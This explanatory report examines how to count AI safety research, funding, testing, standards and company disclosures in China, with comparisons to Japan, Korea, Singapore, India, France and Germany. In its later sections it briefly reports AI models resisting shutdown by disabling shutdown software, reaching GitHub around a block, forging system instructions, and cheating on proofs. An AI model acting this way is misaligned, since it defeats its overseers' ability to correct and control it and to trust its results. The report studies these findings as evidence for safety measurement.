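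China has no equivalent of Coefficient Giving, the American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has paid for much of the independent AI safety work in the West. ChinaTalk cites Forbes' count of 539 Chinese billionaires, worth $2.2 trillion in total, and points out that one or two of them could finance a sizable field.

Corvino begins his explanation with the 2016 Charity Law, which requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. He argues that the government wanted private donors to help provide services it approved of, such as schools and health care, without becoming an independent source of political ideas. As evidence, he cites Article 4, which puts charity under the leadership of the Communist Party. EconoTimes reports that a 2023 amendment added this language, so it cannot explain why no large safety funder appeared before then.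 The rest of his account of the law does not depend on Article 4.

Foreign donors have more experience of funding AI safety, but another law limits what they can do. Under the Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, a foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or file temporary activities through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. Public-security authorities oversee the system. ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh, of the British charity ODI, showing that many Chinese nonprofits that had received 80–90% of their funding from abroad afterwards came to rely on domestic sources for 80–90% of it.

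Domestic giving is much smaller than American giving and comes from different donors.

| Donations in 2023 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |

In the American table, another 19% comes from foundations, the kind of donor that supports most independent safety groups. Chinese donors also favor established causes, with 37% of donations going to health and 25% to education.

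Corvino estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. Even if all of it came from the United States, it would be only about 0.04% to 0.11% of American giving in 2023. The same proportion of Chinese giving would be $9 million to $23 million a year. At an assumed cost of $70,000 a person, that would support roughly 130 to 320 people, which would transform the field in China. So Chinese philanthropy is too small to match Western spending, but its size doesn't explain why independent groups in China have, in Corvino's words, "basically no money".

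The law explains part of this, since a donor would hesitate to support an organization whose subject might become politically sensitive. But it can't be the whole explanation, because donating to scientific research is legal and established in China. A billionaire who cared about AI risk could give to a professor at Tsinghua without founding an independent institute. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) to scientific research in 2023, according to figures from Tsinghua University and Yishan Data cited by EconoTimes, and 1% of that would be about $20 million. The figures don't separate AI safety from other science, so some of the money may already go to it. If very little does, donors' priorities are part of the problem, and it is harder to argue that the obstacle is money rather than belief.

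Corvino's evidence about researchers is also limited to people he met, who were probably more interested in safety than most graduates. A better test would be to see who applies when jobs appear. If ByteDance's 10 vacancies or a new fellowship attracted hundreds of qualified applicants who already knew the subject, that would suggest a shortage of posts. If most applicants were general machine-learning engineers looking for any good job, money could still expand the field, but it would have to create interest in safety as well as employ people who already had it.

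His argument is strongest for independent organizations and weaker for Chinese safety research as a whole. Monthly output of frontier papers rose by more than half between June 2025 and April 2026, with very little philanthropic support. For most groups, the money for that growth most likely came from universities and the state.

### Public grants

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the country's main public funder of basic research, and ministries and cities also run research programs. Since 20 of Concordia AI's 28 key groups are at universities, grants from these bodies could easily exceed all private donations to Chinese AI safety. Those grants would not appear in the charity figures. So even if Chinese AI safety nonprofits had no money, it would be wrong to say the same of the whole field, counting professors' salaries and grants.

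Searching for grants with "safety" in the title would have the same problem with *anquan* as searching for papers. It would be better to start from papers already judged to be about safety. Chinese researchers usually name their grants in the acknowledgments, often with a number, so someone could collect the grant numbers from the papers in Concordia AI's database and look up each award.

Anyone estimating safety funding has to decide how much of each grant to count. Suppose the NSFC gives a professor 2 million yuan over four years, and she credits the grant in ten papers, two of them on safety. Counting the whole grant would give 2 million yuan, while counting a fifth would give 400,000, or 100,000 a year. The whole amount is clearly too high, but a fifth may also be wrong, because papers differ in cost and researchers sometimes credit a grant that paid for little of the work.

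City programs mix safety with other aims even more. Many Chinese cities and districts offer rewards, research reimbursements or computing subsidies to companies that have registered their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that some of the advertised sums reach millions of yuan. The money mainly supports the local AI industry. Many programs require a company to incorporate locally, and some require its model to exceed a minimum size. An official could still describe the subsidies as support for safe AI, because a company has to pass a safety assessment to register. A tally of safety spending should leave them out unless the recipient has to spend them on safety.

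### Selling safety as a service

Registration has also created a market. Companies need CAC approval before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. Applicants must submit a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. They must also show that their models answer sensitive questions acceptably without refusing too many ordinary ones.

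Vendors on Taobao, a Chinese shopping website, offer to prepare the paperwork. ChinaTalk's reporter contacted several, posing as a student startup at Peking University, and received quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One vendor promised to write the materials in 15 working days and refund the fee if the regulator rejected them.

This is mostly compliance with political rules, and very little of it would count as research under any definition. But some larger firms do more than compliance work. RealAI offers adversarial testing and monitoring after release, and often publishes safety papers. NetEase, better known for games, has tested Zhipu AI's models for dangerous capabilities before release. BotSmart, which also sells a translation pen, checks "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to judge the output of others.

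Firms like these could in principle support safety research that philanthropists don't, by using income from registrations to employ researchers and letting them publish. But customers pay for what regulators require, and regulators have so far concentrated on political and social content. The open release of many Chinese models reduces demand further, because a company that builds on an approved model has less to prove. ChinaTalk suggests that AI agents may change this. If regulators make companies liable for what their agents do, keyword lists won't help much, and companies will have a reason to buy serious tests.

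BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028, growing at 22.3% a year. ChinaTalk doubts the forecast, and BotSmart's numbers are inconsistent. At 22.3% a year, 89 billion would grow to about 199 billion by 2028, and reaching 242 billion would take growth of about 28% a year. The 2024 figure is also hard to believe. The CAC has received more than 6,000 filings. If 6,000 applicants had each paid a vendor 80,000 yuan, the highest quote, the vendors would have earned 480 million yuan, about 0.5% of BotSmart's figure for 2024 alone. The other 99% would have to come from services such as testing and monitoring, or from ordinary cybersecurity products that BotSmart includes under *anquan*.

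### Why budgets are hard to compare

Even if someone found the safety budgets of a Chinese laboratory and an American one, converting yuan to dollars would not show which could do more research, because salaries differ. A million dollars might pay four experienced researchers in San Francisco for a year, or many more doctoral students in Beijing.

Adjusting a budget for local prices accounts for lower salaries in China but overstates how much computing the budget can buy, because advanced chips are no cheaper there and American export controls make them harder to get. For example, a laboratory with a budget of 10 million yuan might spend 6 million on salaries and 4 million on computing. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the budget is worth about $1.4 million. If labor costs half as much in China as in the United States, adjusting the whole budget would double it to $2.8 million. Adjusting only the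 salaries gives about $2.2 million, which is a better estimate of what the laboratory can do.

Computing support is hard to value and may not appear in a budget. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that offers grants of up to £1 million and credits for Amazon's cloud computing service, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. The value of such credits depends on whether one uses the advertised price or what the provider spends. The News International reports that ByteDance has promised its new safety team computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models. If ByteDance keeps that promise, the computing could be worth more than the combined salaries of the team's 10 researchers, yet there would be no grant or donation to record.

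Anyone comparing two countries would do better to record people in full-time equivalents and computing separately, in hours of use on a stated type of chip. Budgets could then be used to check these figures. If a laboratory reported 50 full-time safety researchers but a safety budget that could pay for only five, at least one of the figures would be wrong.

### Calls for a minimum

Chinese experts have proposed minimum allocations to safety ranging from 10% of staff or funding to a third of a company's AI research budget. In May 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* listed minimum funding among the topics Chinese experts had recently begun discussing, along with "red lines" that AI must never cross.

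China does not appear to have made any such minimum a rule. Ant Group's claim about its ethics staff described a voluntary choice. ByteDance's promise of comparable computing comes closest to a commitment on resources, but it doesn't specify a percentage.

A minimum share of staff working on safety can also be a much weaker requirement than a minimum share of funding. A developer might spend 300 million yuan a year on researchers and 700 million on computing. If a tenth of the researchers work on safety and earn average salaries, they cost 30 million yuan. Unless they also get computing, the developer meets a 10% target for staff with 3% of this spending. A 10% target for funding would require 100 million yuan.

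Any minimum would also give companies a reason to relabel work they already do. A Chinese developer has to filter political content to register its models, and it could report the cost as spending on *anquan*. If the rule allowed that, some companies might reach 10% without hiring any safety researchers. The government would have to define which work qualified, and inspectors would need access to staff records and computing logs that companies now keep private.

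## Recording government programs and company work

Government bodies and companies do a lot of safety work that never becomes a paper. They test models, write technical standards, meet foreign counterparts and hold back features they consider dangerous. Recording this work requires counting something other than papers. It is best to record what each government body does, because its name is a poor guide to its work.

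### An inventory by function

Several Chinese groups tried to become the country's AI safety institute in 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and websites that claimed to represent a national institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" at the United Nations, and he later led the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in Paris in February 2025.

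A list compiled by name would have four entries, two of them probably for the same body, because the name on Zeng's slide is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. The list would also leave out the think tank CAICT and the standards committee TC260, which do much of the government's testing and standards work but don't have "AI safety" in their names.

Elmgren and Guest had already tried a better method in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an inventory from October 2024. They started from what the British and American AI safety institutes do, then looked for government-linked Chinese bodies doing any of the same things. They grouped this work under technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation. To avoid double counting, they counted research or diplomacy meant to promote a standard only under standards.

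The table uses the same approach but separates research from testing, because a body can test many models without studying why they fail.

| Body | Research | Testing | Standards | Representing China abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | None found | None found | None found | Main function |
| CAICT | Reports on AI risks | Yes, regularly | Yes | Some |
| TC260 | None found | None found | Main function | Little |
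| Shanghai AI Lab | Main function | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Yes | Apparently | None found | Through its director |

An entry in the table shows that an organization does a kind of work, but not how much. Each entry therefore needs dated evidence, such as a test report or a published standard.

### What CAICT tests and what it publishes

CAICT is the easiest of these bodies to follow because it keeps publishing results from the same benchmark. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Jeffrey Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and found that CAICT published new results every quarter. The developers of another, SuperCLUE-Safety, had not added any models since January 2024. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT used various attacks to test seven language models and nine models that also handle images.

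A record of this work should separate the tests CAICT has announced from the results it has published. In February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the results published in 2025 had covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices, and the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. A record based only on the February announcement would credit CAICT with tests for loss of control that it may not have run.

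CAICT's priorities suggest that those tests could take a while. In a November 2025 report, it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term.

The same report contains substantial work on cyberattacks. CAICT had tested 15 open coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. According to Issue 24 of *AI Safety in China*, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and models refused malicious requests to rewrite code only 53.7% of the time.

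Concordia AI's narrow definition covers this subject, but a search for papers would probably miss the study. Even Ding missed it at first and concluded that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed mostly to hallucinations. He corrected this in a March 2026 issue of ChinAI after reading the report.

CAICT also withholds the names of the models behind most of its scores. A tally can record that CAICT tested 15 models from three companies, but readers can't use the results to compare individual developers' safeguards. It is best to count rounds of tests and record the date, subjects and number of models for each. The number of models alone would partly measure demand for testing, since companies choose to register. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that many register because a good score helps them sell their products.

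Other official testing is even less public. The national standard for generative AI lists 31 risks and focuses on censorship. Developers, or agencies they choose, carry out its tests. According to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the authorities also test models themselves before release. This may be the largest testing program in China, with more than 6,000 filings so far, but the results are not public. Much of the testing concerns political content, so an inventory should list it separately and let readers decide whether to include it.

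### Standards

TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, WG9, on March 20, 2026. This was partly a reorganization, because another TC260 group had been handling AI safety along with quantum computing and other new technologies. Counting WG9 as an entirely new program would overstate the change. Comparing the number of standards TC260 drafts each year before and after March 2026 would better show whether its work had expanded.

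WG9's leaders all have jobs elsewhere. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, and one of its four vice-chairs is Wei Kai of CAICT. The other three come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state center for security evaluation. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA's website also lists Zhou and Wei among its leaders. Adding up the leaders of CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, WG9 and CnAISDA would therefore count Zhou and Wei three times each.

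TC260's best-known document on the subject is its AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and ways to address them. TC260 published it in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and again on September 14, 2026. Version 3.0, the latest edition, covers models that obtain permissions or resources without authorization, deceive their evaluators or hide their capabilities. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that this version also covers agents with access to networks and files, which can take real actions if monitoring fails. A tally should count the framework as one document in three editions, because most of the work of defining the risks doesn't need to be repeated for each edition.

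It should also record whether anyone has to comply. The Carnegie Endowment notes that version 2.0 was not binding but could indicate which technical standards and regulations would follow. SemiAnalysis found that version 3.0 still imposes no mandatory duties based on what a model can do.

Voluntary guidance can lose content when it is turned into a standard. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that an early draft of TC260's technical document on testing generative AI mentioned "long-term risks" such as deception and the production of biological weapons. When TC260 began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft of that standard left these risks out. Someone counting titles would record progress without noticing that the part most relevant to catastrophic risk had been removed.

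Planned and proposed standards also need their own entry, and none should count as a standard until TC260 issues it. In January 2025 TC260 published a list of the standards it planned to write to implement its first framework, and by spring 2026 it had not updated the list to match version 2.0 of the framework. A report on agent security that Concordia AI summarized in spring 2026 proposes eight more standards, six of them for the next year or two.

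A growing number of documents might not mean stricter policy either. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration of China has not rushed to write new binding rules since its generative AI regulation, and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. If that is right, the updates partly substitute for regulation.

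### Work by the Shanghai and Beijing institutes

Shanghai AI Lab's papers are already in Concordia AI's database, so an inventory of government work should not add them again. It should include the framework for managing frontier risks that the lab produced with Concordia AI, and the accompanying tests, which covered seven areas of risk. AI Frontiers considers the tests a significant step, because Chinese researchers had previously done little on strategic deception or on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The lab used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. A tally that also includes nonprofits should count this joint work once and name both organizations.

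Some projects fit two columns of the inventory. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote a paper on PACEbench, a benchmark that measures how well models can carry out realistic cyberattacks. They tested seven leading models, and none got past defenses such as web application firewalls. The project is therefore both a research paper and a round of tests. Recording it once under its main function, with a note about the other, would avoid counting it twice.

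Colville describes the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance as working under the city government, though its name suggests a national institute. Singer and colleagues compare its role in Beijing to that of a national safety institute and say it appears to test Chinese models. In spring 2026 the institute released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China. This evidence is enough to record the institute as a local body that does research, but recording its testing requires firmer evidence, such as a report that names the models.

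Zeng, the institute's director, also wrote an article for Communist Party officials in September 2026 arguing that nobody should build or deploy superintelligence until people can be sure of controlling it. The article may matter a great deal for policy, but it isn't research, so it shouldn't count toward the institute's output.

### One institute, several or none

CnAISDA shows how much the choice of unit can change a count.

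| What the tally counts | CnAISDA's contribution |
|---|---|
| Bodies that represent their country as its AI safety institute | 1 |
| Institutions doing work related to AI safety | At least 5 |
| Bodies with their own staff, budget or tests | 0, on the evidence from 2025 |

The five are Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which sits under the industry ministry. According to Singer and colleagues, the last has little connection with AI, so it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development.

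Any of these counts can be useful, but mixing them causes errors. Three bodies in the inventory above test models or appear to. Crediting CnAISDA with its members' tests would raise the count to four, even though no one had tested another model.

Staff and budget are the clearest evidence of whether CnAISDA has any capacity beyond that of its members. Britain set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. Its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English.

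That evidence is now more than a year old, so anyone making a new inventory should check again. Job advertisements, a line in a ministry's budget or a test report in CnAISDA's own name would each show that something had changed. CnAISDA could also do real work with borrowed staff. If CAICT lent it two engineers half-time, the inventory should count one more full-time equivalent at CnAISDA and one fewer at CAICT.

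People who regard CnAISDA as a serious start can point to its leaders and its government backing. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, told the 2024 World AI Conference that humanity would certainly be eliminated if it did nothing about advanced AI. Xue Lan advises China's State Council, and Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. An official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in 2025. With their connections and an official platform, its leaders could later persuade the government to pay for tests and research.

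The case for calling it mostly symbolic is that this hasn't happened yet. After the Communist Party leadership called for AI oversight in July 2024, many observers expected an institute that would test Chinese models. AI Frontiers describes the result as more of an "engagement platform". Singer and colleagues think the government probably supports it mainly to take part in international discussions. A network of existing institutions can do that without placing new demands on Chinese developers.

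Both readings appear in the AI Frontiers article and in the longer paper on which it is largely based, which is by the same authors and is evidently the one by Singer and colleagues. The readings differ mostly on what CnAISDA might become. CnAISDA should add nothing to a measure of present research effort beyond what its members already do, but it should have its own entry in a measure of China's willingness to discuss catastrophic risks with other countries.

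### The SemiAnalysis review

Companies' safety work is harder to record because much of it happens in private. SemiAnalysis's review of published safety results, which the press reported in October 2026, covered Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

According to Arab 48, the researchers listed 857 releases, of which 741 were models for products and 116 were for research. For each one, they recorded the release date, the license and whether the weights were available. They then searched model cards (documents that describe a model and its limits), launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

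A result had to contain a number or a substantive finding on a topic such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It also had to match the specific release, so a result for a company's main model did not count for the smaller versions. Of the 31 releases that qualified (3.6%), only nine had results available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 other releases, so the remaining 13 presumably had some information but no qualifying result.

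The rule about versions strongly affects the percentages. Suppose one company releases a single model and publishes a safety test for it, while another releases a model in ten sizes and publishes the same test for only the best one. The first scores 100% and the second 10%, though they did the same amount of safety work. The second could reach 100% by running an automated test on the other nine and publishing the scores. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies because developers name and divide their releases differently.

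The long period also makes the overall figure hard to interpret. A release from 2021 counts as much as one from 2026, though the older model was far less capable and few people then expected safety results. It would be more informative to give percentages for each year and for only each company's most capable models.

A narrower finding avoids most of these problems. The Indian Express reports that, according to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Releasing more small models would not change this finding.

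SemiAnalysis also warned that a lack of published results does not prove that nobody ran tests. DeepSeek, for example, states that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the documents released with the company's V3.2 model, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results.

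Chinese rules make some private testing likely, since companies must file a safety assessment to register a model. Compliance Week reports that regulators also collect information on safety controls during inspections. Many of the 813 releases may therefore have had some official testing, at least for political content. It is much less certain that anyone tested them for dangerous capabilities. In an interview summarized by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular adversarial testing and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

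Tests by outsiders can fill some of the gap. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of a new DeepSeek model. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but this fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* calls such a public assessment by a Chinese group unusual. Fangcun ran the tests through DeepSeek's public interface without funding or special access, so a tally should credit the work to Fangcun, not DeepSeek.

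SemiAnalysis did not calculate a figure for American companies, so its 3.6% doesn't show that Chinese companies do worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but SemiAnalysis also counts minor launches. If an American company had published results for ten flagship models and released 90 small or experimental ones without any, it would score 10%. A fair comparison would require listing every American release since 2021 and searching each release's documents in the same way.

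The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has graded Chinese and American companies on the same criteria. In its index of December 2025, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all received grades in the D range, and no company scored above the C range, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. None of the three Chinese companies had a public safety framework, but the reviewers praised China's requirements to label AI content and report incidents. The index gives a more balanced comparison than setting SemiAnalysis's percentage beside an impression of American practice, but its grades are a panel's judgments about policies and behavior and do not measure how much safety work each company does.

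Companies' accounts of incidents are another source, and they also vary in detail. Colville found DeepSeek the most forthcoming of the Chinese developers. DeepSeek reported that during training its model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub after the company had blocked the usual route, and had tried to forge system instructions. MiniMax described models cheating on mathematical proofs but did not say whether any had tried to leave their test environment. Since 2025 Chinese rules have required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. A company that has published no incidents may have had none, or may have reported them only to the government.

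### Commitments and new departments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The text closely followed pledges by developers from several countries at the Seoul AI summit that May. In July 2025, companies signed a slightly expanded version under CnAISDA's name, with more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not take part. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on agent safety.

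Adding these signatures together would be misleading, because some companies probably signed more than once and signing requires little of a company. Dividing each pledge into parts that someone can check would be better. If a pledge had three parts, such as publishing a safety framework, testing before release and reporting the results, 17 signatories would give 51 items. The tally could then record how many of those items the evidence supported each year.

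The Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the Seoul commitments in 2024, and two others, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in 2025. Signatories promised to produce frameworks that set thresholds for unacceptable risk. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the three had fulfilled the commitments, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai, still had no public framework in December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute reported that the company was working on a plan for existential risks.

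Companies may also take useful steps they had not promised. Inferential Gap (2026) credits Z.ai with two of the most significant frontier safety moves by any Chinese developer in just over a month that summer. Concordia AI drew attention to the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September. A staged release can slow a company down and lose it customers without producing a paper or a test score. The record should include the decision, its date, and who had access at each stage.

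Concordia AI's newsletter of October 15, 2026 covered a new safety department at ByteDance, evidently the Alignment and Preparedness team. For now, a tally can record only that the department exists and is hiring. Later entries could record how many positions it filled, what tests it published and whether it had the power to delay a release. That power would be the best evidence of its influence, but companies seldom disclose it.

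Setting up a department can also change a count without changing the work. If ByteDance moved five existing safety researchers into the new team, a count of people on named safety teams would rise from zero to five. A count of full-time equivalents would stay the same if the compiler already knew about those five.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's public Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform can show results that developers have not published. Concordia AI released version 2.0 at the World AI Conference on July 19, 2026. Because the platform scores models rather than safety work, it should appear only once in a tally of that work, as a Concordia AI testing project.

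Concordia AI's results can worsen while the amount of safety research grows. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. But Chinese researchers had also been publishing more frontier safety papers.

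These findings are compatible because a more capable model can do more harm with the same safeguards, so risk may rise even when researchers and developers put more work into safety. Changes to the tests in version 2.0 might also explain some of the August increase, and readers should rule this out before comparing scores from the two versions.

The monitor could still help show whether company work has any effect. Someone could compare the change in ByteDance's scores after its new department began work with changes at other Chinese developers that have similarly capable models. If ByteDance improved more, that would be some evidence that the department had made a difference, though the company might have adopted safeguards from elsewhere at the same time.

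## Applying the count to other countries

The same procedure can count AI safety research in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, France and Germany, although it misses different work in each country. People often describe all six as outside the Anglophone ecosystem, which can mean either that their researchers publish in another language or that they have few ties to the English-speaking funders, forums and laboratories that dominate AI safety. Researchers in Singapore and India mostly publish in English and can still go unnoticed, while some French and German researchers are well known in the English-speaking network.

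### Language and network

The authorship of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that writing in English isn't enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 57 writers and senior advisers, including people at France's national computer science institute Inria, the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, and the Berlin think tank KIRA Center. None of the 57 is listed at an institution in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India, though all four countries had representatives on the panel that commented on the drafts.

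India and Japan alone account for about 6% of the safety articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's data, so a random selection of 57 authors would include about three from those two countries. The report covers only frontier risks, and Indian and Japanese researchers may do less work on those. But a lack of contacts probably explains part of the gap.

Weak ties can also affect how outsiders rate a company. AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports that the French developer Mistral, new to the Future of Life Institute's safety index, finished last of nine companies in the July 2026 edition, behind three Chinese ones. The institute's president said that Mistral, unlike most companies, had not answered its questionnaire. Mistral objected that the criteria penalize models with open weights, but the three Chinese companies also release many such models.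 Mistral's rank could reflect weaker practice or missing information, and readers can't tell how much each contributed.

Other work is hard to find because it uses different terms. The French government has promoted a "European Trustworthy AI Foundation" whose partners include DFKI, a German AI research center, and ActuIA puts France's membership of the network of AI safety institutes under "trustworthy AI". Some researchers work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system stays within set limits. A paper on proving that a small neural network can't steer a vehicle off the road would count under ETO's definition but not under Concordia AI's, and a search for "AI safety" might miss it.

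Searches in the local language can mix safety research with security research. The German word *Sicherheit* covers both, like the Chinese *anquan*. French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) uses both for the same agreement. Japanese and Korean have separate words for security, so this confusion should be less common in those languages.

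A compiler can measure the effects of language and network separately by starting with papers already known to be about safety. The table gives an invented example of 100 Japanese papers. An author has a tie to the network if they have a grant from, or a co-author at, an organization on a list the compiler fixed in advance.

| Kind of paper | Known papers | Found by the tally |
|---|---|---|
| In English, with a tie to the network | 30 | 27 |
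| In English, without a tie | 40 | 16 |
| Only in Japanese | 30 | 3 |

The tally omits 54 papers, 27 of them in English. Searching in Japanese could find at most the other 27. To find the rest, the compiler would have to look through the publication lists of Japanese laboratories, including those that no safety organization mentions.

### Six countries in ETO's data

The Emerging Technology Observatory has two top-ten lists of countries, one by number of safety articles and one by number of top-cited safety articles. If a country is on only one list, the table gives the highest number it could have for the other measure.

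| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Top-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 | 264 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13 | 100 |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | 32 | At most 99 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 26.9 | At most 99 |
| Singapore | At most 931 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | 165 |
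| South Korea | At most 931 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | 99 |

India's output has risen quickly, which its six-year total doesn't show. At a steady annual growth rate, India would have gone from about 65 articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024, and Germany from about 270 to 640. If each had added a fixed number of articles every year, India would still have published more in 2024, about 730 to Germany's 610. India therefore probably produced more safety articles that year than any country except the United States and China. But it started from so few articles that some of the growth could come from better records of Indian authors' employers in recent years.

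Only 4.3% of India's safety articles are among the most-cited 10%, compared with 10.2% of Germany's. Differences in the articles' age can't explain this gap, because ETO ranks each year's articles separately. The Indian papers may be weaker or on less popular subjects, or their authors may be less well known to the people who would cite them. Blind grading of papers from both countries could test the last explanation.

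Singapore, by contrast, doesn't appear in a list of countries by total articles, but other researchers cite its papers heavily. Even if it had as many safety articles as Japan, 17.7% of them would be top-cited, compared with 13.9% of American ones. Joint papers with Chinese and American researchers probably raise Singapore's rate.

Germany's rank depends more on the definition of safety. The Technical University of Munich has 340 articles in the data. Bosch has 93, more than Nvidia or Baidu. Bosch makes car parts and industrial equipment, so many of its articles are probably about driving and machinery. Counting only frontier safety would remove those articles and might lower Germany's rank considerably.

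### Government institutes since 2024

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists only seven jurisdictions that had an AI safety institute or something similar in October 2024: Britain, the United States, Japan, the European Union, Singapore, France and Canada. The "first wave" consisted of the British, American and Japanese institutes, which were technical government bodies that worked on the safety of advanced AI and had no power to regulate it. South Korea, India and Germany have since joined them.

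| Country | Body | Main work | Latest published staff or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) | Guides, testing tools, standards | About 30 staff, March 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Research Institute | Policy, evaluation, technology | 8 staff in late 2024, with about 30 planned |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Testing, safe design, governance | $50 million grant from October 2022, for its parent center |
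| India | India AI Safety Institute | Tools and frameworks, through partner institutions | None found for the institute |
| France | INESIA | Evaluation, support for regulators | None found for the institute |
| Germany | German AI Safety and Security Institute | Evaluation of advanced models | None found |

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory. It has three divisions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. Eight people came from ETRI at the start, and the institute planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to the same newspaper's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. A tally should include only the eight until someone confirms that the others arrived. The AI Basic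 Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis, according to the OECD.

Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* lists the directors of the KAIST AI Research Institute and Seoul National University's AI Reliability Research Center among the guests at the opening. Both centers are obvious places to look for papers, although neither has "safety" in its name. ETRI reports that its researchers spent more than five years leading work on an international standard for testing AI systems. A count of papers would miss that work.

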